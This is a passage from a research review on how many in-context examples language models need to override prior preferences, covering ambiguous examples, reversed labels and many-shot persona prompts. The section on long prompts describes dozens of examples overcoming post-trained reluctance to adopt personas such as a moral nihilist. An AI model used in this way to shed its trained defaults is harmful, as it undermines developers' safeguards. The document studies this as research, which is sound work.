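More ambiguous examples are a poor substitute for a few informative ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* reports figures comparing two Qwen3 models with 30 and 235 billion parameters, which are larger than most models in this literature. In the sports task, the model had to name the sport associated with a country. In the people task, it had to name a person associated with a company, such as its founder.

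For each task, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* used one pool of ten ambiguous pairs and one of ten identifying pairs. In the sports task, an identifying pair named a distinctive national or traditional sport, while an ambiguous pair named a sport that could be linked to the country in several ways. The test questions came from the same list in both conditions.

| Task | Examples | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying |
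|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 2 | 12.2% | 17.6% | 26.5% | 42.1% |
| Sports | 4 | 15.1% | 41.0% | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| Sports | 8 | 16.4% | 55.9% | 20.2% | 60.2% |
| People | 2 | 73.5% | 90.8% | 71.3% | 94.0% |
| People | 4 | 77.5% | 95.0% | 70.8% | 93.1% |
| People | 8 | 82.0% | 99.0% | 64.8% | 84.5% |

*Mean accuracy over five repetitions of 100 prompts. The standard deviation between repetitions was below ten percentage points throughout.*

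For both models and both tasks, two identifying examples gave higher accuracy than eight ambiguous ones, though the difference was slight for the smaller model on sports. On the sports task, adding identifying examples raised accuracy considerably, so the gap between the pools grew to about 40 points. On the people task, the gap stayed roughly constant, and the larger model's accuracy fell with eight examples from either pool. The paper does not explain this drop.

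"Ambiguous" has a looser meaning here than in the past-tense test. A country's sport may be weak evidence for the right rule, whereas "put: put" gives no reason to prefer the past tense to copying. The two pools also contain different countries and companies, some of which may have been more helpful for the test questions. No prompt combined the pools, so the results cover only prompts whose examples were all ambiguous or all disambiguating.

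### Varying the share in small trained models

The same paper varies the share of ambiguous examples in several steps, using two-layer transformers trained from scratch. The demonstrations added two numbers, with results wrapping round at 17 as hours do at 12. The model had to work out whether the operation was addition, subtraction or multiplication. The ambiguous example was always 0 and 0, for which all three operations give 0. In the disambiguating examples, each operation gave a different answer.

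The experimenters used prompts of 1 to 64 examples and set the chance that each example would be identifying at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The table groups some of their results into rows by the expected number of identifying examples.

| Expected identifying examples | 100% identifying | 50% identifying | 25% identifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7% | 43.8% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 25.3% | 28.7% |
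| 8 | 6.3% | 10.7% | 13.2% |
| 16 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

*Error in identifying the task, averaged over five trained models.*

Both the number of identifying examples and their share of the prompt's examples affected the error, but the number had the larger effect. Going from four identifying examples to eight cut the error by more than half at every share. With four identifying examples, adding three ambiguous examples for each one raised the error from 18.3% to 28.7%.

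Part of that rise comes from random variation in how many identifying examples each prompt contains. A prompt of 16 examples that should contain four identifying ones on average might contain only one or two, and such prompts have a much higher error. This variation accounts for about a third of the rise, according to an original estimate made by interpolating between the errors in the 100% column. The rest appears to come from the filler itself.

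That effect may be specific to these models. They were trained on pairs of numbers drawn evenly from the whole range, so a prompt full of repeated zeros would have been unlike their training data. The three operations were also equally likely in advance, so the experiment measures how filler slows the identification of a task but doesn't test how models overcome a default.

### Prompts that mix two tasks

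Ambiguous examples still fit the intended rule, but other prompts mix examples of two tasks, so neither task fits every example. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied how models divide their answers between the tasks.

They first trained a small GPT-2 model, with about 86 million parameters, to copy one character from a string of eight. All the examples in a training prompt copied the character in the same position, such as the second. They then tested the model on prompts in which some examples copied the second character and the others copied the sixth. The probabilities it gave the two answers roughly matched each position's share of the examples, so when the examples were evenly split, each answer got about 50%.

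A Bayesian learner that assumes one rule governs the whole prompt would behave differently. Suppose 24 examples follow one task and 16 follow the other, and each example shifts the log odds by 1 towards its task. The majority task leads by 8, so a learner with no prior preference would give it a probability above 99.9%. A model that followed the shares would give it 60%, regardless of the number of examples, as long as the shares stayed the same.

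Large pretrained models followed the shares less closely. Xiong and colleagues gave the older models GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5 72B 20 examples of each of three or four tasks, in random order. When the tasks were to write a sum in digits or in English, French or Spanish words, Llama favoured digits, Qwen favoured English and GPT-3.5 favoured none strongly. When the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent or capitalise its name, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital.

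Defaults therefore persisted through 60 or 80 examples, as the log-odds model predicts when contradictory examples are equally common. But a low probability may reflect a task's difficulty rather than a preference against it. All three models gave almost no probability to naming the last letter of a word, which Xiong and colleagues describe as harder than other tasks. Because the experiment kept the tasks equally common, it does not show how large a majority of examples would have overcome each preference.

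### A few disambiguating examples in thousands

The most systematic test of small shares of disambiguating examples used fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. They paired each of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with each of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". In each of the 20 tasks, both features matched the labels of the ambiguous training sentences.

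They then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with disambiguating examples, which supported the linguistic feature and contradicted the surface one. They compared 12 models that they had pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion.

| Words of pretraining | Share at which the linguistic feature began to overtake the surface feature |
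|---|---|
| 1 million | Not reached by 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already in transition at 0% |

*Results over all 20 tasks.*

The amount of evidence a model needed depended on its prior, as the log-odds account would predict. More pretraining moved that prior towards the linguistic features. In one task, sentences could be sorted by whether they contained an irregular past-tense verb or by whether they were in title case. RoBERTa-base adopted the verb rule when 10 of the 10,000 sentences were disambiguating. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words did so reliably only with 100.

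The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually stopped using title case on this task but never adopted the verb rule. A model can therefore stop using its default feature without learning to use the alternative.

Control tests with unambiguous training data showed that most of the models could detect both kinds of feature. Warstadt and colleagues excluded results from models that failed these tests, so the remaining differences reflect what the models prefer more than what they can detect. Si and colleagues' experiments on GPT-3 lacked this control. How strongly a model prefers a feature also depends on the competing feature. RoBERTa models strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features, whereas both GPT-3 models preferred sentiment to capitals.

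This design is a useful model for an experiment on prompts, but its percentages do not apply to prompts. Fine-tuning went through each sentence five times and adjusted the weights after every batch of 16, while a prompted model reads its examples once. One disambiguating example in a ten-example prompt is already a 10% share, a hundred times RoBERTa-base's 0.1%. Testing shares below 1% would take a prompt with more than a hundred examples.

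Warstadt and colleagues also kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results cannot show whether RoBERTa-base needed 10 disambiguating sentences or needed 0.1% of its training sentences to be disambiguating. With a training set of 100,000 sentences, 10 might still have been enough, or it might have taken 100.

### Separating the number from the share

Most of these experiments, like the half-and-half test on GPT-3, change the number of disambiguating examples and their share together.

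| Experiment | Total examples | Disambiguating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, GPT-3 | 16 | 0 or 8 | 0% or 50% |
| Bakalova and colleagues, ten-example prompts | 10 | 3 to 10 | 30% to 100% |
| *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* | 3, 5 or 10 | 1, 2 or 3 | 30% to 40% |
| *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Qwen3 | 2, 4 or 8 | None or all | 0% or 100% |
| Warstadt and colleagues, fine-tuning | 10,000 | 0 to 100 | 0% to 1% |

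*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* is the exception, because it keeps the share nearly constant while the number rises. But its main results average over the three prompt lengths, and it does not deliberately vary the share.

A direct test would fix the number of disambiguating examples and vary the number of ambiguous ones. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* illustrates a suitable task. "Japan: Tokyo" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", while "Australia: Sydney" fits only "name the largest city". An experimenter could put four examples like Australia in every prompt and add 0, 4, 12, 28 or 60 like Japan. The share of disambiguating examples would then fall from 100% to about 6%.

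If accuracy on the largest city stayed constant as filler was added, only the number of disambiguating examples would matter over that range. If accuracy fell, prompts containing only filler would help show whether the filler was diluting the evidence or favouring the capital. If it was favouring the capital, the model's probability of naming the capital would rise as more filler was added to those prompts.

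Repeating the series with 8 and 16 disambiguating examples would produce a grid like the one for the small transformers, but with exact numbers instead of random ones. Each row would show the effect of filler, and each column the effect of adding disambiguating examples at a constant share. Prompts with the same total length would lie along the diagonals.

Several details could otherwise spoil the comparison:

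- **Position.** Filler placed after the disambiguating examples also moves them further from the question. The experimenter would need to try filler before, after and between them.
- **Length.** Filler makes a prompt longer as well as more ambiguous. Unrelated text of the same length would show how much of any decline comes from length alone.
- **Starting point.** The disambiguating examples should bring the model close to its crossover before any filler is added. Gemma's scores on past tenses were mostly too near 100% to reveal a modest cost.
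- **Scoring.** Recording the probability of both answers, not just the top one, would also show whether the model was choosing between the two rules or giving some other answer.

No published experiment of this kind appears to have used a current large model. The rearranged Gemma results come closest for a pretrained model, and suggest that a few disambiguating examples can be enough when the default is weak and the intended rule is familiar.

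## Small sets of examples with reversed labels

Reversed labels are a harder test than a choice between two familiar features, because a prompt that labels happy reviews "negative" and angry ones "positive" contradicts the ordinary meaning of both words. All the models in the experiments below date from early 2025 or earlier, and many are small.

### What accuracy below 50% means

Suppose a prompt labels "A joyful, funny film" as negative and "A dull, endless mess" as positive, then asks for the label of "I loved every minute". A model that has learned the reversal answers "negative". Researchers usually count this as an error because they score answers against the original labels.

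A model that gets 80% of reviews right with ordinary demonstrations would get 20% right if it reversed every answer, while guessing would get about 50% right. To score well below 50%, a model has to recognise the sentiment and consistently choose the opposite word, so a very low score is a sign that it has learned the reversed labels.

This reasoning requires a test set with about as many positive items as negative ones. Otherwise it can mislead, as in one of Krishna Kumar's tests, where Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, had to say whether two sentences meant the same thing. It scored 33.5% with one reversed demonstration, which looks like a successful reversal, but it also scored 33.6% with one ordinary demonstration. It was probably giving nearly every pair the same answer, which was right a third of the time. A low score is evidence of reversal only if the same model scores high with ordinary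 labels.

### Larger models and the share of reversed labels

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from March 2023, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei, Lu and colleagues raised the share of reversed labels in steps. They tested models from OpenAI and Google on six two-label tasks, with 32 examples in each prompt.

| Model | Accuracy with every label reversed |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 22.5% (90.3% with none reversed) |
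| PaLM, best case | 31% |
| Original GPT-3, all sizes | No lower than guessing |
| Flan-PaLM, all sizes | No lower than guessing |

*Averages over the tasks. PaLM is a Google model with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM is its instruction-tuned version.*

The accuracy of small models barely changed, even when every label was reversed. Text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, which is about 84% of the drop that would have occurred if it had reversed all its answers (to 9.7%).

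Lu and colleagues conclude that the ability to override the meaning of labels emerges as models grow. They find this surprising because larger models presumably have stronger priors too. In the log-odds formula, the strength of the evidence must grow faster with model size than the prior does.

The evidence that model size affects whether a model reverses its answers is weaker than the main claim suggests. The argument is partly circular, because Lu and colleagues class the largest original GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, as "small" on the grounds that it behaved like the small models and did not reverse its answers. OpenAI had also not published the sizes of its later models. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison, since its three versions had the same training data and differed only in size.

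The exception was the task with the labels "subjective" and "objective", where accuracy fell in every model family and at every size. Lu and colleagues have no explanation for this. Models may have only a weak prior about how to apply those two words, so the examples would have less to override.

Models almost always did better when "foo" and "bar" replaced the label words than when the labels were reversed. Both versions required learning an equally new pairing, but only the reversed labels contradicted the words' usual meanings. This supports the idea that the model's prior makes reversed labels hard to learn. The largest gap was 74 percentage points, for OpenAI's text-curie-001 on film reviews. That model could evidently learn a pairing from 32 demonstrations, but not when the pairing conflicted with the meanings of the label words.

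The experiment kept the length of the prompt fixed, which limits what a flat curve can show. In the log-odds formula, ordinary labels cancel reversed ones, so if a share *q* of the labels is reversed, the evidence for the reversal is

$$\text{evidence} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(2q - 1)$$

With the earlier illustrative constants (a prior of −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5), a model given 32 demonstrations would cross 50% when about 85% of the labels were reversed. With a prior of −6, it would stay below 50% even if all 32 labels were reversed, but would reach 50% with 36 reversed demonstrations, four more than the experiment used. So we can't tell from a flat curve at one prompt length whether a model will never reverse or just needs slightly more examples.

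### Losing the ability and recovering it

Instruction tuning made PaLM worse at following reversed labels. Flan-PaLM stayed closer to the ordinary labels than PaLM did at every size and on every dataset tested. But tuning helped when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher on average than PaLM of the same size. Lu and colleagues infer that tuning improved the model's ability to learn from demonstrations but strengthened its reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more.

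Krishna Kumar's data allow a second comparison, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. After eight reversed demonstrations, the base version was less accurate on six of the eight tasks, including film reviews (37.4% against 47.4%). But text-davinci-002, which reversed its answers more fully than any PaLM model, was also instruction-tuned. The loss therefore seems to depend on how developers tune a model.

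Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tried to undo it. They fine-tuned Flan-PaLM on prompts built from 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. The model therefore had to work out the task from how inputs were paired with labels. The training prompts contained no reversed labels.

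Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in both the demonstrations and the answer key, so a higher score means that a model followed the reversed labels more often. Before symbol tuning, all the Flan-PaLM models scored far below random guessing. Symbol tuning raised their scores by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion, which brought them level with the original PaLM models or slightly above.

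On average, though, the new scores were not significantly better than guessing. Symbol tuning had clearly weakened the default, but the models reliably followed the reversed labels on only some datasets, again including the one with subjective and objective sentences. The test prompts had four demonstrations per class, compared with 16 in the earlier study, so the models might have followed the reversal more often with longer prompts.

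The mix of training data also mattered. For prompts with arbitrary labels, performance improved little once about 16% of the tuning data used symbols as labels, but for prompts with reversed labels, it kept improving as that share rose. The tuning also lowered the smallest model's accuracy with ordinary, meaningful labels by 6 to 7 points. Weakening a prior makes a model easier to redirect, but it also removes some of the help the prior gives when labels have their usual meanings.

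### A theory of the size effect

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation. In this account, a small model uses only the most important features of its input. A large model also uses less important ones, and so picks up more of the noise in the demonstrations.

They prove this for two simplified transformers. The first predicts a number that is a weighted sum of input features. Its size is the number of feature directions, *r*, that its attention layer can use. After training, the best network of size *r* keeps the *r* directions along which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. Suppose those directions already contain everything the task needs. A larger network with *r*′ directions then does worse by approximately

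$$\text{extra error} \approx \frac{r' - r}{M}\left(S + \sigma^2\right)$$

where *M* is the number of demonstrations, *S* is the strength of the useful signal and σ² is the amount of random error in the labels. The additional directions contribute nothing useful, and with few demonstrations they pick up chance patterns. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the disadvantage. If the task does depend on a minor feature, the larger network can have the advantage instead.

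The second network classifies inputs by a combination of two features, and its size is measured by its number of attention heads. The version with more heads again lets in more noise.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the reversed-label test on Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, with 16 demonstrations and five tasks. As the share of reversed labels rose, accuracy fell more in the larger models. When they inserted irrelevant sentences into prompts, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 attended mainly to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter version also attended to the irrelevant ones.

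The theory accounts for only part of the size effect, because it treats reversed labels as random noise. That is reasonable while fewer than half the labels are reversed, since each further reversal makes the labels less informative. Above 50%, further reversals make them more informative again, and at 100% they consistently follow a different rule.

Shi and colleagues do not discuss complete label reversal, but the formulas for the two networks imply that its effect would not depend on size. The first network's output is a weighted sum of the demonstrated labels, so reversing all of them would exactly reverse its answer. The second network's units come in matched pairs that cancel the change, so its answer would stay the same. Lu and colleagues instead saw large models follow a complete reversal and small ones ignore it. The theory therefore accounts less well for how large models overcome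 a prior than for why they are easier to disturb.

### A limit that more examples did not remove

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) make the strongest case for a lasting limit, in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, all of which are now old. They measured performance at every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the prompt. For film-review sentences, the maximum was 140 on LLaMA-2 and 66 or 67 on the others.

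They could do this because a language model computes a prediction at every position in a text, so a single pass through a prompt of 140 demonstrations gives its prediction for each label given the ones before it. They also recorded the probability of each label, whereas Lu and colleagues had recorded only the model's answer.

With enough reversed demonstrations, the models' accuracy on the reversed labels rose significantly above guessing. But their predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and this difference remained when the curves levelled off. Kossen and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one label and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. For two labels, the maximum is 0.69, assuming natural logarithms.

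| Task | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Subjective or objective | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Financial sentiment (three labels) | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Hate speech | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| News topic (four labels) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

*Entropy with reversed labels minus entropy with ordinary labels, at the longest prompt. Where there were more than two labels, each label moved on to the next one in a cycle.*

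A gap of 0.52 is large. Because entropy cannot be negative, LLaMA-2 7B's entropy on film reviews with reversed labels was at least 0.52, the entropy of a model that always splits its probability about 79 to 21. The gap on this task was much smaller at 70 billion parameters, but the gap on news topics was largest at that size, so increasing model size did not reliably remove the gap. The small gaps for subjective and objective sentences fit the exception Lu and colleagues found. A small gap can also mean a model was uncertain under both kinds of label.

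Two further tests suggest that models struggle with reversed labels because the labels contradict their usual meanings, not because the pairings are new. Models learned the arbitrary labels A and B more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than reversed ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for which class. Most models also learned, to some extent, to tell which of two of the researchers had written a private message, a task that could not have been in their pretraining data.

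Kossen and colleagues found that explaining the reversal in words did not remove the limit. Instructions saying, for example, that negative means positive and vice versa sometimes helped when there were few demonstrations. The advantage disappeared in longer prompts, and performance levelled off at about the same point as without the instructions.

In the log-odds formula, an instruction would shift the prior. If the prior were still limiting the models at the longest prompts, that shift should still have helped. Either the instruction loses its influence as demonstrations accumulate, as Kossen and colleagues suspect, or the ceiling has another source. Arora's version of the theory has such a ceiling, because a model can assign a high probability to the rule and still apply it imperfectly.

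Another possible explanation is that the models forget earlier examples. In a separate test, Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to reversed labels partway through the prompt, or from reversed to ordinary. After equal numbers of each, the models leaned towards whichever kind had come last. Such forgetting would limit the total evidence a model can accumulate from the examples, like the discount that Gupta and colleagues fitted to coin flips. A prompt with half its labels reversed is also neutral only if the two kinds are well mixed.

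Whether the plateau shows that in-context learning cannot overcome preferences from pretraining depends on what "overcome" means. Kossen and colleagues conclude that it cannot, because an ideal learner would become as confident in the reversed labels as in the ordinary ones, and the models did not. The crossover count uses a weaker standard, under which a model has switched once it gives the reversed label most of the time. Kossen and colleagues also dispute the claim by Lu and colleagues that small models ignore reversed labels, since a model's probabilities can change substantially before its top answer does.

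The plateau might also be slow growth. At α = 0.75, doubling the length of a prompt raises the evidence by only 19%, which would be hard to see over the last few dozen demonstrations. Kossen and colleagues think more data is unlikely to close the gap, but their models could not process longer prompts. Researchers could try hundreds of reversed examples only once later models had longer context windows.

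### Fine-tuning on the same kind of examples

If the limit comes from prompting, changing the model's weights should overcome it. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. The model had to read directions such as "Take 7 steps. Turn around." and say whether they led back to the starting point. In the reversed version, "Yes" and "No" were swapped, so the right answer was "No" if the directions did lead back.

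The experimenters compared three ways of using a small set of examples: putting them in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on them one at a time, and fine-tuning it on prompts that each contained several examples. With prompting alone, the model did very poorly on the reversed labels. Both kinds of fine-tuning did significantly better, and fine-tuning on prompts with several examples did best.

With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning seemed to have an advantage because it was close to guessing, while the methods that used prompts scored below chance. Those methods worked out the right answer but gave it using the labels' ordinary meanings. Adding a warning that all the answers were flipped considerably improved both kinds of fine-tuning.

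The examples therefore contained enough information to learn the reversal, and a 27-billion-parameter model could represent it. The comparison somewhat favors fine-tuning, which could go through the examples up to 15 times, while a prompted model reads each prompt once. The task also requires several steps of reasoning, so the result may not apply to film reviews, where a model can judge the sentiment almost immediately.

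### Zero by definition

Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors* (November 2025) concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of labels in models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, the most pessimistic finding of these studies. It covers eight tasks, with one, two, four or eight demonstrations in each prompt. The conclusion rests mainly on a measure called the semantic override rate, which was zero in every condition.

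The measure could not have come out any other way. For a test item with true label *y*, let φ(*y*) be the reversed label and *f(x)* the model's answer. With reversed demonstrations, the override rate is

$$P\big[f(x) = y \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = \varphi(y)\big]$$

The reversal changes every label, so *y* and φ(*y*) are never the same. To score on a happy review, a model would have to answer "positive" and "negative" at once. A model that reversed every answer would score zero, as would one that ignored the demonstrations or answered at random. The study's 320 zeros, one for each combination of model, task and random seed, therefore don't show whether models can learn a reversal.

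The ordinary accuracy figures are more useful.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.8% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8% | 76.1% | 71.7% | 68.0% | 55.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 84.2% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
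| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.9% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.1% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |

*Accuracy against the ordinary labels on film-review sentences, by number of reversed demonstrations.*

By the eighth example, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the study's main model, no longer defaulted to the ordinary labels, but it did not reliably reverse them either. The base version reversed them more often. Its accuracy against the ordinary labels was 37.4%, which means it gave the reversed label on nearly 63% of reviews. It scored 91.9% with eight ordinary examples, so the low score reflects the reversal. This contradicts the claim that no model of this size can learn to reverse labels.

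All eight models were still losing accuracy between the fourth example and the eighth, where the test ended. The log-odds formula gives a rough estimate of how accuracy might have changed with more examples. For the instruction-tuned Llama, eight examples shifted the log odds by about 2.3. If α were 0.5 from that point on, 16 examples would bring accuracy down to about 26%, and 32, the number Lu and colleagues used, would bring it below 10%. These estimates are this report's own extrapolation from one curve, and a plateau like the one in Kossen's experiments would make them wrong. A test with 16 examples would have helped considerably in showing whether accuracy kept falling.

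Gemma 3 1B at first moved in the opposite direction, and a single reversed example raised its accuracy on ordinary labels from 48.9% to 84.0%. This rise is visible only if the model is also tested with no examples. The example's label was wrong, but it showed the model what kind of answer to give, which Pan and colleagues call task recognition. The model began to shift towards the reversed labels only when it was given more examples.

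The prompts also made it harder than in the earlier studies for a model to follow the reversed labels. Each prompt opened with an instruction to classify the review's sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", which stayed the same when the demonstrations were reversed. A model that answered "POS" for a positive review was therefore following the instruction. Lu and colleagues used only inputs and outputs, with no instruction to contradict the demonstrations.

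One of the low scores may be partly due to shortened prompts. On full-length film reviews, Mistral 7B fell to 37.0% with eight reversed examples, but it also fell from 90.9% to 76.0% when the number of ordinary examples rose from four to eight. Krishna Kumar cut prompts to 2,048 tokens by removing text from the start. Eight long reviews may have exceeded that limit, in which case the cut removed the instruction and the earliest examples.

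### What an average near 50% can hide

The instruction-tuned Llama's score of 47.4% could have the same causes as a score near 50% in a test of feature choice. The model might also reverse the labels for only some of the reviews. These causes have different implications for a longer prompt. Suppose a test has equal numbers of happy and unhappy reviews, and the experimenter draws many different sets of demonstrations.

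| What the model does | Happy reviews correct | Unhappy reviews correct | Accuracy for each set of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | Always near 50% |
| Always answers "positive" | 100% | 0% | Always 50% |
| Reverses fully with half of the sets and not at all with the others | 50% | 50% | Near 0% or near 100% |
| Reverses only the more obvious reviews, which make up half the test | 50% | 50% | Always near 50% |

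The third model has learned the reversal perfectly from some prompts, so its 50% is an average over prompts where it has switched to the reversed labels and prompts where it hasn't. A few more examples would probably make it switch on the rest. The first model has stopped using one rule without learning another, and more examples might or might not help. To tell the fourth model from the first, the experimenter would have to score obvious and subtle reviews separately, or repeat the same review with different demonstrations and check whether the answer stays the same.

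Tasks with more than two labels partly show what the model is doing, because an answer can match neither the ordinary rule nor the reversed one. In Krishna Kumar's news task, the reversal shifted each of four topic labels to the next, so that world news became "sports" and sports became "business". With eight such examples, the instruction-tuned Llama gave the ordinary label 43.9% of the time and the shifted label 20.8% of the time. The remaining 35.3% of its answers matched neither, compared with a total error rate of 14.4% when the demonstrations had ordinary labels. On this task at least, much of the lost accuracy came from confusion rather than from following the new rule. However, a cycle of four labels is harder to work out from eight examples than a simple swap, so the film-review score could still come from a model that had learned the reversal from some prompts and not from others.

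## Prompts with dozens to hundreds of examples

Krishna Kumar tested at most eight reversed examples, but the log-odds model predicts that a longer prompt would complete the switch. Bigelow and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this idea, measuring models' answers at 25 prompt lengths from 0 to 128 examples.

### A slow start and a sharp rise

The prompts tested had every number of examples from 0 to 8, then more widely spaced numbers ending with 96, 112 and 128. Each result is an average over 100 random prompts containing a persona's yes-or-no answers. The answer matching the persona was "Yes" for half of its 1,000 statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that always answered "Yes" would score 50%.

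Without examples, models rarely answer like two of the personas, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. Bigelow and colleagues attribute this to post-training, the tuning that developers do after pretraining. A preference from post-training may be easier to overcome than one from pretraining, such as the preference for the ordinary meaning of the word "positive".

With Llama 3.1 8B, the first few examples changed the answers only slightly. The probability of the persona's answer then climbed steeply and levelled off close to 100%. The crossover came before the 128th example for these two personas and for three others that the model also resisted at first. The crossover point varied by persona, so no single count describes even this one model. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B produced similarly shaped curves.

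Models adopt some personas more readily, such as someone interested in science or music. The curves for these personas started higher, and some rose more sharply or levelled off sooner, as expected if the prior sets the starting point.

Activation steering was a more direct test because it changed the strength of the default while the examples stayed the same. Steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples needed, and steering away from it increased the number. In long prompts, the models gave the persona's answer almost every time at every steering strength in the main range, so the examples overcame the default even when steering had strengthened it. Much stronger steering pushed the share of persona answers towards 50% at every prompt length, probably because it disrupted the model's processing.

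These results are good evidence that dozens of examples can overcome a preference that a handful cannot. We can't infer much from them about how often this happens, because Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that they expected models to adopt almost completely within 128 examples. Preferences that survive 128 examples were therefore unlikely to be tested.

Every example also supported the new persona, so the curves can't show how a long prompt of mostly ambiguous examples would perform. With the illustrative constants used earlier, a prompt in which only a quarter of the examples disambiguate could need 256 examples to reach the crossover, twice as many as in the longest prompt tested here.

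### What the correlations test

The log-odds formula predicted the measured probabilities closely.

| Test | Model | Correlation with measured probabilities | Correlation with measured crossover counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five resisted personas | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Five resisted personas | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Five resisted personas | Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Resisted personas | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | |
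| Readily adopted personas | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | |
| Reversed sentiment labels | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | |

*All correlations are for data that the experimenters held out when fitting the formula.*

The experimenters tested the formula on held-out steering strengths, not on longer prompts. For each persona and model, they had 725 averages, one for each combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. They held out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the formula's four constants to the rest, and predicted the held-out curves. The fitting data therefore already included prompts of 128 examples.

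Predicting whether 128 examples would work from results with 16 is harder. To test whether the formula can do this, one would fit it to the short prompts alone and use it to predict results for the long ones. Arora and colleagues ran a test of this kind, but it did not identify a single best law for large pretrained models.

A high correlation is also easier to get when most curves rise from near 0% to near 100%, because many S-shaped formulas would fit that rise. The correlation may be lower for the readily adopted personas partly because their curves cover a narrower range.

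### The 70-billion-parameter model

Llama 3.1 70B adopted the personas after a few examples, whereas the smaller models often needed more. This supports the suspicion, based on Samanta and colleagues' coin-flip tests, that crossover counts from small models are too high for larger ones. Bigelow and colleagues tested four models, all less capable than current leading models, and left tests on larger models to future work.

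Under the log-odds model, the larger language model might switch faster because it starts with a weaker default or because it gets more evidence from each example. A weaker default would show up as a higher probability of the persona's answer with no examples, and more evidence per example would show up as a steeper curve. A model that learns more from each example should also switch faster on other tasks, but we couldn't infer its default on film reviews from a weak default against one persona.

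### Reversed sentiment in long prompts

In a separate test, Bigelow and colleagues used sentences from financial news labeled positive, neutral or negative. They rotated the labels, so that each class of sentence took the label of another, and measured the probability of the rotated label. Guessing among three labels would score 33%.

The model needed substantially more examples to follow the rotated labels than to adopt a persona, which fits the other evidence that the ordinary meanings of label words are hard to override. But the comparison isn't exact, because the tasks differ. To adopt a persona, the model has to choose between two consistent sets of answers. To follow the rotated labels, it has to classify each sentence and then convert the result using a new three-way code, and it may have needed some of the additional examples to learn that code.

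The results don't show whether the plateau that Kossen and colleagues found with shorter context windows disappears in longer prompts. A measured curve that levelled off at 80% could still correlate strongly with a predicted curve that continued to 100%, so a correlation of 0.96 does not rule out a plateau. A better test would compare the models' final probabilities under reversed labels with those under ordinary labels, as Kossen and colleagues did.

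Few other published tests from 2025 or 2026 used 100 or more examples that conflict with a preference the model already had. None appears to have repeated the film and restaurant experiment with that many examples or varied the mixing ratio in such long prompts. Most research on long prompts measures only whether accuracy improves on tasks with ordinary labels, where the model's default usually helps.

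### Adopting a rule or copying a similar example

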